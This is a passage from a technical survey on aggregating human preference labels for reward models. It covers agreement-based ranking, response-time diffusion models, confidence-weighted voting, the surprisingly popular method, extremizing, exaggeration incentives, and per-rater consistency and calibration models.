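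The method uses only the order of the signals. It sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to those nearer the top. When the signal is stated strength, each group contains only one rater's labels, so raters who tend to report strong preferences don't get more influence than those who report weaker ones. When the signal is response time, the groups also separate long texts from short ones. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

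The same eight-billion-parameter model was trained 30 times with each version, on different splits of the data and with one of the four labels drawn at random for each pair. The table shows average scores, with 95% confidence intervals, on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6% ± 0.9 |
| Stated strength | 53.2% ± 1.2 |
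| None (plain Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% ± 1.0 |
| Random order | 47.7% ± 1.7 |
| Response time | 47.2% ± 2.0 |

Ranking by a random order scored about five points below plain training, so ranking by a useless signal does harm. Response time did no better than the random order. Stated strength was clearly better than either, so it contains information, but it barely improved on ignoring strength, and only agreement gave a clear gain.

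Agreement had some advantages in this comparison, because its score includes stated strength and draws on four people's opinions of each pair, while plain training used one. The score counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as one half, so three clear votes for A and one slight vote for B give (3 − 0.5)/4, or 0.63. *ResponseRank* reports that agreement matched plain training with about 30% fewer pairs, but it used about 2.8 times as many labels because four people had judged each pair.

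Agreement also allowed longer rankings, with 4.6 comparisons on average. Most rankings based on stated strength had only two, and a third of the labels could not be paired at all. Agreement still outperformed plain training when its rankings were limited to two comparisons, but longer rankings worked better, which may explain part of its advantage over stated strength.

Agreement also differs from strength of preference. Four people can all slightly prefer the same poem, while two people who care intensely can disagree. Ranking by agreement widens the score gaps on pairs where most people prefer the same option. This brings the scores closer to the population's choice probabilities, but not to average utility when a minority cares more.

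The gains were mainly in safety, mathematics and a category of questions with several equally good answers. In mathematics, and to some extent in safety, one answer is better by a standard that most raters share, so agreement is evidence that a label is correct. The improvement therefore probably comes from pooling beliefs better, and it is weaker evidence about whether the method would help with poems.

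### Response times

Response times are attractive because they cost almost nothing to record. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options seem about equally good. The diffusion model, the psychological model that Echenique and colleagues use, makes this precise. A person gathers noisy evidence that drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap, and decides when the total reaches a threshold h in either direction. The model implies

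P(A) = σ(2 × h × gap)

average time = h × (P(A) − P(B)) / gap.

The choice probability depends on the product of the threshold and the gap, as before, but the average time depends on them differently. Someone with a gap of 1 and a threshold of 1 picks A 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Someone with a gap of 2 and a threshold of one half also picks A 88% of the time, but takes 0.19 units on average. So in this model, we can use timing to distinguish two raters who have the same choice probabilities.

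Response times also help measure large gaps, where raters nearly always make the same choice. With a threshold of 1, raters pick A 98.2% of the time at a gap of 2 and 99.97% at a gap of 4. Detecting that difference from choices alone would take many labels, but the average response time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, used this to train reward models on choices and response times. Their method first makes rough estimates of the reward gap and the expected time, then corrects them to limit the effect of errors in either. They tested it on image pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of people's preferences among generated pictures. It estimated rewards more accurately than training on choices alone and led to better decisions on new pairs.

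This favourable result from May 2025 doesn't contradict the poor one on MultiPref, because it used simulated choices and times for real image pairs. Sawarni and colleagues generated the choices and times from the diffusion model, using an existing reward model as the truth, and analysed them with the same diffusion model. They also assumed that everyone shares one reward function. The experiment shows how much a method can gain when times behave as the theory predicts, but it doesn't test whether real raters' times do so.

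MultiPref records the total time raters spent on a pair. That total includes answering questions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and writing a justification, so raters may have spent only a small part of it choosing. Long answers also take longer to read. Sawarni and colleagues point out that researchers often treat the time to take in two images as constant, but that the time for text may depend on its content. A fairer test would time the choice separately from the other questions.

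Simulations in *ResponseRank* show how much differences in raters' speed can matter. When all the simulated raters worked at the same speed, a model that converted response times directly into preference strengths ranked 81.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 76.0% for plain training. When their speeds varied, the model's accuracy fell to 64.8%, compared with 76.9% for plain training. Comparing times only within groups that shared a speed gave 80.8%. The simulated differences in speed were large, but smaller ones would have an effect in the same direction.

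The most relevant result for pooled human feedback is from Echenique and colleagues, who allow for raters with different preferences. They prove that the average reward gap can be recovered from choices and response times, even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. To estimate the gap, they count each choice as +1 for A or −1 for B, multiply it by a weight that depends on how long it took, and average the results. They show that only one smooth weighting works for every mix of preferences.

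In the earlier poem example, where 30% of raters prefer A by 4 and 70% prefer B by 1, B wins the majority vote. If all the raters share a threshold of one half, A's supporters decide about twice as fast as B's. The weights reflect this difference, and with enough raters the estimate approaches the true average of +0.5, in A's favor. This is consistent with the proof that choices alone can't reveal average utility, because the method also uses decision times.

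The method estimates the threshold from the data but assumes that everyone has the same one. The estimate depends mainly on the fastest responses, so careless clicks could be a particular problem. In simulations, and on data from people choosing between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, the method did as well as a version given the threshold in advance, while estimates from choices alone converged on the wrong value. Choosing between two payments is much simpler than comparing two long answers, and standard datasets for training language models don't yet record the response times needed to test the method on them.

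Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a shared threshold amounts to assuming a shared β. This is the same assumption needed earlier for average utility, that people who choose more reliably also care more. Measuring each rater's threshold separately would not fully remove it, because the diffusion model also assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy per second. Suppose two raters both have a gap of 1 and a threshold of 1, but one thinks four times as fast. In the model, the faster rater's choices and response times are identical to those of someone with a gap of 2 and a threshold of one half. A developer who interprets response times as strength of preference would wrongly conclude that the faster rater cares twice as much.

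## When confidence deserves extra weight

On a question of fact, raters who are more likely to be right should have more influence, regardless of how much they care about the answer. If raters make their mistakes independently, there is an exact formula for how much more.

### The best weights for votes

Suppose that either A or B is correct, with even chances beforehand. A rater who is right with probability p picks A. This is p/(1 − p) times as likely to happen if A is correct as it is if B is correct. When raters err independently, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

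log-odds that A is correct = total of log(p/(1 − p)) for raters who pick A − the same total for raters who pick B.

Each vote should therefore have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds that the rater is right. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the votes is right more often.

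A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If a 90% rater picks A and three 60% raters pick B, A is still right with a probability of 73%. It would take six 60% raters to outweigh the 90% rater. In this group of four, the best policy is always to follow the 90% rater. A majority vote, with a coin toss to break ties, would be right only 76% of the time.

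Less accurate raters can still improve a group's judgment if their votes get less weight. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) consider two raters who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one of the 90% raters. Weighting the votes optimally raises this to 92.7%, because the 60% raters then decide the outcome only when the two better raters disagree.

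The formula also applies to preference labels. If all raters judge the same reward gap, each rater's log-odds of picking the better answer are β × gap, so their weight should be proportional to their β. Standard reward-model training weights every label equally, so it makes less use of careful raters than it could.

Developers rarely know p and have to estimate it, for example from questions with known answers. A rater who gets ten out of ten would then have an infinite weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses a safer weight for short tests, the share of correct answers minus one half. However, this weight makes less use of a single very good rater. A rater who scored 90% would only tie with four who scored 60%.

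### Shared errors and false certainty

Berend and Kontorovich consider independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the formula. Suppose six raters, each right 60% of the time, all look up the answer on the same unreliable website and always agree. Together they provide no more evidence than one of them would, but the formula gives them a combined weight of 2.43. This always outvotes a rater who is right 90% of the time, so the group is right 60% of the time instead of 90%.

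Dependence can even make unanimity a bad sign. In an artificial example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority and reject a unanimous vote.

A developer might replace each rater's average accuracy with their stated confidence on each question. This works if the rater is well calibrated, meaning that they are right 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. But if a rater says they are 99% sure and is right only 70% of the time, the formula gives them a weight of 4.60 instead of 0.85. That is enough to outweigh two raters with 90% accuracy who both disagree with them, even though the two would be right 97% of the time in such cases.

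People also use confidence scales differently. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites numerous studies in which the same expression of confidence reflected very different uncertainty in different people. One remedy is to give volunteers test questions first and select those who answer well and whose confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. *Design and evaluation of crowdsourcing platforms based on users’ confidence judgments* describes a system that does this and then weights the selected volunteers' votes by confidence.

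### Following the surer person

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied whether pairs of people can make good use of each other's confidence. Participants saw two brief displays of striped patches and said which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person answered alone, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. The researchers measured how sensitive each person and each pair was to differences in contrast.

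In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar sensitivity did better together than their better member did alone. In another, 14 pairs learned the right answer after every trial but could exchange only their choices, and the benefit disappeared. A further 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they still benefited. The gain therefore seems to come from sharing how sure they were on each trial rather than from finding out who was usually right.

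The results fitted a model in which the surer person prevails in a disagreement. If the two members' sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the model predicts that

sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Two equally good observers should together be 1.41 times as sensitive as either alone. But if one is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, the pair should do worse than its better member. One experiment tested this with 11 pairs by secretly adding visual noise to one person's display on some trials. In most cases below the 41% limit, the pair did worse than its better member. A poor observer sometimes has a strong but mistaken impression, which counts as much as an equally strong impression from a good observer.

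In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) found a similar benefit without conversation. In the first study, 38 people did the same kind of visual task alone and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat matched them by accuracy into 19 pairs, adjusted for general differences in how they used the scale, and took the surer person's answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the surest person's answer from groups of three raised the figure to 71.9%.

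Koriat then reanalysed two experiments on comparing lines and shapes, which deliberately included many items that most people get wrong. The surer person was right 85.9% of the time on items that most people got right, compared with 82.5% for the better member. On items that most people got wrong, the surer person was right 19.9% of the time, the better member 26.6%, and the less sure person 31.9%.

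Koriat's explanation is that people draw on a shared stock of cues, and feel sure when the cues that come to mind support the same answer. Confidence therefore rises with an answer's popularity, whether or not the answer is correct. When two people disagree about whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* reports that researchers have since observed this link between confidence and popularity in several domains.

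Asking one person twice helps less than asking two people. When participants repeated the line and shape tasks after a week, using the answer each person was more confident in improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points on the items that most people got right. The correlation between two answers was 0.63 when they came from the same person and 0.02 when they came from different people.

Koriat concludes that following the more confident person is generally a good policy for someone who can't tell the two kinds of item apart. That seems reasonable when questions are typical of their subject, but it is riskier for developers who select difficult questions or want to correct popular misconceptions.

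### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, argue that no method based only on votes and confidence can solve this problem. In their two idealised examples, people who reason perfectly from what they know are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

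| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who answer yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical in both cases, and the average probability of "yes" is exactly one half. Only people's predictions of how others will answer differ. In the Philadelphia example, everyone knows that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 67% would say yes even if it weren't. They don't know which is true, so their predictions fall between these figures. The actual share of yes votes is 67%, which is lower than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

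The method chooses an answer using the same principle that Prelec's earlier payment scheme used to reward honesty. Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

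Shared knowledge can mislead a majority, as it did with the artworks. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each of them hesitates to call an unfamiliar work expensive, and voting counts that knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time.

Results are weaker for future events. In three preregistered studies, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) found little difference between the methods (*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*).

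| Share predicted correctly | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 110 American election races | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The participants in the basketball study knew far more about the sport than ordinary students did. Among people with high scores on a knowledge quiz, the surprisingly popular method also came first for football, with 60.2%, and for elections, with 82.7%. In football, it beat weighting by confidence by only one game. The method probably works best when a minority knows something that others don't and is aware that they don't, which is less common when predicting the result of a game.

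People who described themselves as extremely knowledgeable about politics did worse than the full sample under every method, but there were only 32 of them. That left about seven predictions per race, so the comparison is a weak test of whether self-declared experts know less.

None of these experiments asked people how sure they were when comparing AI answers, and the earlier result on stated strength didn't measure confidence in being right. The questions about capitals and line lengths also had short, checkable answers, whereas a rater who compares two long explanations may be sure about one paragraph and have missed an error in another. Developers could test whether more confident raters are more often right by including some pairs with known answers, or pairs that experts have judged, and asking raters how confident they are.

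In a related test, *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had four language models choose between answers in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. A majority vote matched the dataset's labels 72.2% of the time. Weighting each model by the log-odds of its estimated accuracy raised this to 73.7%, slightly above the best single model's 73.1%. The weights reflected each model's accuracy over many questions, not its confidence in each answer.

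Ai and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a version of the surprisingly popular method gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority voting does. They suggest that language models lack the strong shared biases that the method corrects in people. Their version infers each model's predictions from how often the models agree, so it doesn't test what would happen if the models predicted one another's answers themselves.

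### Pushing the average outward

Forecasters often correct an average probability by moving it away from one half, a practice called extremizing. A common version multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a that is greater than 1:

log-odds of the final forecast = a × average log-odds.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron and colleagues explain one reason to move an averaged forecast further from one half. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near the ends of the scale tend to pull the average towards one half. Suppose the evidence justifies log-odds of 3, or a probability of 0.95, but one forecaster's log-odds are 2 too high and another's are 2 too low. They report 0.99 and 0.73, which average 0.86. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 0.95, so this reason applies mainly to linear pools.

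The other usual reason to give confidence extra weight is that raters have different information. If three raters each have independent evidence that makes them 70% sure of A, the rule for combining votes adds their log-odds, which gives 93%. Any average would stay at 70%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average doesn't combine the forecasters' information, so changing the weights is not enough.

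In the example with three raters, the average log-odds should be multiplied by 3 if the raters' evidence is fully independent and by 1 if they all rely on the same evidence. Satopää et al. (2014) estimate this factor with a statistical model. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* acknowledges that the practice has worked well on geopolitical questions but criticizes the extra free choice it gives analysts. A factor that suits one group of forecasters may be wrong for another whose members share more information. If they also overestimate how much they know, the average may already be too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when analysts should instead move the average forecast towards one half.

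Sometimes multiplying the average log-odds by a factor can't recover what the group knows. *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) gives an example with three possible outcomes, x, y and z. Half the experts know that y didn't happen, and the other half know that z didn't. Everyone gives x a probability of one half, although together they have enough information to be certain of it. The average log-odds of x are zero, so any factor leaves the pooled probability at one half. To reach certainty, the experts would have to exchange information, either directly or by watching one another trade.

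Extremizing and giving confident people more weight can move a forecast in opposite directions. Extremizing moves the pooled forecast further from 0.5 in the direction it already leans, while extra weight for some people can move it to the other side of 0.5. In the earlier example with five traders, the logarithmic pool was 0.37 and the most confident trader had a belief of 0.95. Extremizing by doubling the average log-odds lowers the forecast to 0.26. Giving the most confident trader four times the weight of each of the others raises it to 0.69.

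In reward modelling, multiplying every reward gap by the same factor leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. It has the same effect on the trained language model as dividing the penalty weight λ by that factor. Developers who lower λ therefore give the pooled labels more influence over the model, whether or not the raters had independent evidence.

### When no answer is correct

The rule for weighting votes assumes that people have what *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* calls "identical objectives" and differ only in their ability to achieve them. Raters who disagree about the goldfish poems may want different things from a poem. Someone who is 99% sure they prefer A is probably right about their own taste, but that is no reason to give their taste more weight than another person's.

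Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no choice is correct in itself, the correct choice could be defined as the one a majority of a very large population would make. Raters would then get more weight the more often they agreed with that majority. If a rater who loves striking poems agrees with the majority on only 30% of pairs, their weight would be log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so each vote they cast for a poem would count against it. This weighting makes sense for predicting what most people like, but not for giving everyone a say.

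The surprisingly popular method has a similar problem. Prelec and colleagues say it could apply to panel decisions about artistic merit, but in their study of art, participants estimated market prices, which are facts. If more people prefer a poem than raters predicted, that may show only that the raters underestimated how common this taste is.

Stated confidence might still help identify raters who have no settled preference. Giving less weight to people who say they are unsure would reduce the influence of some arbitrary labels, but it would also reduce the influence of people who feel torn because they care about several things. For matters of taste, strength of preference is therefore a better reason than confidence to give a rater extra weight.

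The main argument for counting strength of preference is that equal votes let people with little at stake overrule those with a lot at stake, which can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a chatbot's users form three equal groups, and each group cares about a different topic. On its own topic, a group prefers one style of answer by 5, while the other two groups prefer the opposite style by 1. Under majority voting, each group loses 5 on its own topic and gains 1 on each of the other two. If every group instead got its way on its own topic, each would gain 5 there and lose 1 on each of the others. Every group would be better off by its own standards, so the argument doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's.

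The case for one person, one vote is that influence should not depend on how strongly people feel or say they feel. Counting votes equally requires no common unit of utility. When there are only two answers, it also gives people no reason to exaggerate, because voting for the answer they prefer is the best way to help it.

### The incentive to exaggerate

Graded labels give people a reason to exaggerate. In the earlier example with five raters, two said that poem A was much better and three said that B was slightly better, so A won under the scaled loss by 6 to 3. If B's supporters also say "much better", B wins by 9 to 6. Honest raters lose influence to those who exaggerate, and once everyone exaggerates, the grades carry no information and the result is the same as with plain votes.

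*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that many ways of pooling judgements are open to strategic voting. Suppose five users rate how cautious a chatbot should be, from 0 to 100, and the developer takes the average. Four of them answer 20, 30, 50 and 60. The fifth wants 70, but can raise the average from 46 to 52 by answering 100. If the developer takes the median, the result is 50 either way. Francis Galton also used the median, to pool around 800 people's estimates of a quantity. But the median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far an answer lies from the middle, so it also ignores some sincere strong opinions.

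On questions of fact, developers can penalize raters for exaggerating their confidence. Under the scoring rule from the football contest, someone who is 80% sure expects 36 points for reporting that honestly and only 22 for claiming to be 99% sure. Pennock and Wellman similarly point out that market traders have to back their stated positions with money, whereas ordinary pooling methods rely on the assumption that people are honest.

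Developers can't check a preference for a poem against an outcome and penalise exaggeration, but they can limit how often raters express strong preferences. If each rater could say "much better" only ten times in a hundred comparisons, they would have to save it for the cases they care about most. In the three-group example, each group would use its strong labels on its own topic and win there by 3 to 2 under the scaled loss.

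Such a limit gives everyone the same total influence, so it corrects for raters who use strong labels freely. However, it hides differences in how much people have at stake overall. A student who needs to hear about a college grant would get no more strong labels than someone who mildly dislikes bullet points. Raters could still act strategically by saving their strong labels for comparisons they expect to be close.

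## Models that keep track of who gave each label

If each preference label includes even a random identifier for the person who gave it, a developer can see which labels came from the same rater. The developer can then estimate how consistent each rater is, how each rater uses a rating scale, and how tastes vary across the pool. Each estimate relies on an assumption about what the raters have in common.

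### A separate β for each rater

The simplest models assume that everyone shares the same reward gaps and differs only in consistency. The probability of the whole set of labels is then the product, over all the labels, of

σ(rater's β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

Training adjusts the scores and β values to make this product as large as possible. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model and shows how to compare raters who all judge the same pair many times. If one rater picks the better answer 88% of the time and another 62%, their log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the first rater's β is about four times the second's, whatever the gap between the answers' scores. The choices determine only this ratio, not the β values themselves.

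They tested this on simulated raters with β values of 0.01 and 1. They call the mean squared error of 0.061 accurate, but it implies a typical error of about 0.25, a quarter of the more consistent rater's β.

Real raters seldom judge the same pair many times, so developers have to estimate the scores and the β values together. If the fitted gap is 1 on every pair, the best β for a rater is the log-odds of how often they pick the higher-scoring answer. A rater who picks it 88% of the time has a β of 2, and one who picks it half the time has a β of zero. Since the scores come mostly from other people's labels, β measures how closely a rater agrees with the rest of the pool.

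The fit also gives consistent raters more influence. When two answers have equal scores, a label from a rater with consistency β pulls the gap between them towards the chosen answer with a force of β/2. On a question of fact, this weighting is close to the optimal one described in the previous section.

A developer who knows the β values can also choose which rater to ask. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues with three raters and three kinds of item, an algorithm that chose the rater for each question learned the items' values more accurately than one that picked raters at random. The most consistent rater was not always the best choice, because a noisier rater's mistakes show how far apart two items' values are.

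### How a consistent minority can look careless

Suppose 70% of raters prefer plain poems, 30% prefer striking ones, and every rater picks their favourite kind 88% of the time. About 65% of the labels favour plain poems, so an ordinary reward model scores plain poems 0.63 higher than striking ones.

A model with one shared taste and a separate β for each rater can reproduce everyone's choices exactly. It puts plain poems ahead by 1 and gives the majority a β of 2 and the minority a β of −2. Each minority vote for a striking poem then counts as evidence for plain ones. If the model is rescaled so that the majority has a β of 1, the lead is 2, about three times the ordinary model's estimate. If the developer doesn't allow negative values of β, the minority gets a β of zero and its labels have no effect.

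The opposite solution, which ranks the striking poems higher and treats 70% of raters as picking the worse poem, fits the labels equally well. So the developer has to assume that most raters are trying to pick the better answer. That assumption is reasonable for a question of fact, but for poems it makes the majority's taste the standard.

A rater with a minority taste can also lose influence over matters of fact. Suppose half of a rater's comparisons concern facts, where they pick the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and half concern style, where they pick it 12% of the time. Overall they agree with the scores half the time, so their estimated β is zero and the model gives no weight to any of their labels, including the factual ones.

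Asking some questions twice would help show whether a rater with a low β is careless, because someone who reliably prefers striking poems would usually give the same answer both times. Without such a check, a low β is weak evidence of carelessness. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, and that a system might then ask some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias.

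### Consistency predicted from a rater's profile

Many raters give too few labels for a reliable β of their own. In their December 2025 work on uncertainty in reward models, Liu and colleagues instead predict β from a rater's profile:

β = fixed part + weighted sum of the rater's characteristics.

They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that an existing language model extracts from the prompt and answer. The loss is hard to minimize over both sets of weights at once but easier when either set is held fixed, so their algorithm adjusts the two sets in turn. They prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of labels if the algorithm starts close enough to the true values.

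They applied the method to 42,306 comparisons derived from PRISM, using profiles that included age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity and experience with language models. Raters aged 55 to 64 had an estimated β 0.28 higher than the baseline group. Being somewhat familiar with language models added 0.20, fluent English added only 0.01, and being unsure whether one had directly used language models subtracted 0.08. The unit comes from fixing the weight of one characteristic at 1.

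Liu and colleagues interpret these as differences in rationality, though they could partly reflect differences in taste or strength of preference. The reported 95% interval for one age group, 0.183 to 0.192, is probably too narrow because the calculation treats all the comparisons as independent. At most 1,500 people made them, so each person made about 28 or more on average.

The method also estimates how uncertain each reward is. For one prompt, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the data did not show which was better. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the generated answer with the highest lower confidence limit. A separate reward model rated this cautious choice above the ordinary one in 17 of 20 comparisons, mostly by small margins. Both choices used the same fitted reward model, so these comparisons don't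 show whether allowing β to vary improved the scores.

### Discounting labels that look biased

Even a careful rater can make predictable mistakes. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

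Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary β from label to label rather than from rater to rater, and do not need to know who gave each one. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The label's β is then

σ(k × (threshold − D)),

which is near 1 for a label that seems sound and near zero for one that seems biased. The constant k sets how sharply it falls. The judge assesses the answer the rater picked, so a rater who avoids the trap in a difficult question keeps their full influence.

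They tested the method on CogBias, a set of questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with the adjusted β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. No fixed β can help here, because it changes the size of every gap without changing which answer leads. With the adjustment, one label favouring the correct answer can outweigh three favouring the biased answer if its β is more than three times as large as theirs.

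The method's benefit depends heavily on how accurately the judge detects bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed-β training. For the four kinds it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most one point.

All the test questions had a best answer, so this method pools beliefs. A judge has no comparable standard for poems and might label an unusual taste as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism. They defend this reinterpretation only for situations where psychologists have found that people choose less rationally.

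### Calibrating each rater's scale

When raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, some give higher numbers than others and some use more of the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, describes a correction that a developer can apply after training the reward model. It assumes that

rater's score = a × reward + b + noise,

where the slope a shows how far the rater stretches the scale and the offset b shows how generous they are. (Raj calls the offset β, but it has nothing to do with consistency.)

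A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each rater's slope and offset towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate).

Suppose that offsets have a variance of 100 across raters and that individual ratings have a noise variance of 400. With four ratings, the sampling variance of a rater's mean is also 100, so the weight is one half. The model then treats a rater who seems to score 20 points above average as scoring 10 points above. With 36 ratings, the weight rises to 0.9 and the correction to 18 points.

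Raj tested the method on PRISM, which has scores from 0 to 100, with 1,394 raters. The typical error in predicting a rater's scores was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 after moving those lines towards the average. The last figure is an 8.6% improvement over the single line. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the improvement was 9.7%.

Most of the gain on PRISM came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%. Offsets reduce the error even when the rewards are shuffled at random, since a developer can learn that someone gives high ratings without knowing anything about the answers. Offsets cancel when the same rater compares two answers, and a positive slope doesn't change their order, so accuracy at predicting the better of two answers stayed at 68.3%. The method leaves out differences of taste, because everyone with a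 positive slope ranks the answers in the same order as the shared reward model.

Calibration could help with raters who say "much better" freely. Dividing each rater's scores by that rater's slope would bring the scores closer to a common scale, but this assumes that everyone cares equally about the answers.

The method does worse than a single line with around three ratings per rater and needs about five to do better. It made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. It moves estimates furthest towards the average for raters with few ratings, so if an under-represented group supplies fewer ratings, the method removes more of what is distinctive about that group. Raj recommends checking for this.

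The results do not carry over to every kind of data. On MultiPref, which has ordered grades instead of continuous scores, Raj used the spread of ratings to predict an 18% improvement but found 0.5%. In another test, which grouped scores by prompt instead of by rater, errors more than doubled with two of the four base models.

Raj's results also suggest that raters with the same profile can use a scale very differently, which matters for whether profiles can replace identifiers. Of six characteristics of PRISM raters, only gender had a clear relation to either the slope or the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. This does not contradict the age differences found by Liu and colleagues, who studied the consistency of choices.

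### Two comparisons from each rater

Labels linked to their raters can also reveal differences in taste, much as repeated questions can. Suppose half the raters in a pool pick a striking poem over a plain one 88% of the time, and the other half pick the plain one equally often. Two such choices by the same rater will match 79% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody has a preference.

One pair of questions is not enough to describe the divided pool fully, because the same 79% would result if 58% of raters always picked their favourite kind and the other 42% had no preference. To find the whole mix of tastes, a developer needs many different questions and a model that connects them, such as one in which each rater values an answer by a weighted sum of its features.

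Halpern and colleagues describe two results for models of this kind, one by Chidambaram and others for noisy choices and one by Ge and others for perfectly consistent choices. Under mild conditions on the model, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the full distribution of tastes. Cherapanamjeri and others obtain a similar result by asking people to pick the best of three answers. These results assume an unlimited number of raters, and they don't imply that a developer can learn much about any one person from two labels.

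Halpern and colleagues conclude that a developer who knows this distribution could pursue any social goal, including more equal outcomes. But Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a weighted average is the only way of combining utilities that gives the same ranking for every set of utilities consistent with the choices.

Choices reveal only differences in utility, so they can't show which group is worse off. Suppose one group values answers A and B at 4 and 1, and another values them at 2 and 3. The lowest value is 2 under A and 1 under B, so A looks fairer. Adding 5 to both of the first group's values changes none of its choices, but now the lowest value is 2 under A and 3 under B, so B looks fairer. A has the higher average in both cases. Pursuing equality therefore requires both better data and a decision about what counts as zero for each group.

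### Correcting for disagreement during training

Instead of identifying the full mix of tastes, Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to adjust DPO. Their correction to the pooled choice probability, described earlier, depends on the variance of raters' gaps. Anonymous labels can't provide that variance, but pairs of labels from the same person can:

variance of gaps ≈ (P(picks A twice) − P(picks A)²) / (slope of the curve)²,

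where the slope is that of σ at the average gap. The numerator is the variance of raters' choice probabilities, and dividing by the squared slope turns it into a variance of gaps. Nobody has to answer the same question twice. A model learns from linked labels on different prompts how likely one person is to make any two choices, and then predicts the result for a repeated pair.

In a simulation with three types of user and 40 possible answers, average utility was highest for answers near the favourites of the two outer types. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured the higher-utility answers. A correction stronger than the theoretical one came even closer to the best policy.

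The approximation is poor when some preferences are very strong. In the original poem example, the variance of the gaps is 5.25, but the formula gives only 1.9 at the true average gap. This is because A's supporters pick it 98% of the time, so their choices reveal little about how much stronger their preference is. Starting from the ordinary fit, the correction would move the pooled gap from −0.07 to about −0.12, even though the average gap is +0.5. The correction enlarges the pooled gap because disagreement shrinks it, but here the pooled gap has the wrong sign, so enlarging it moves it further from the average.

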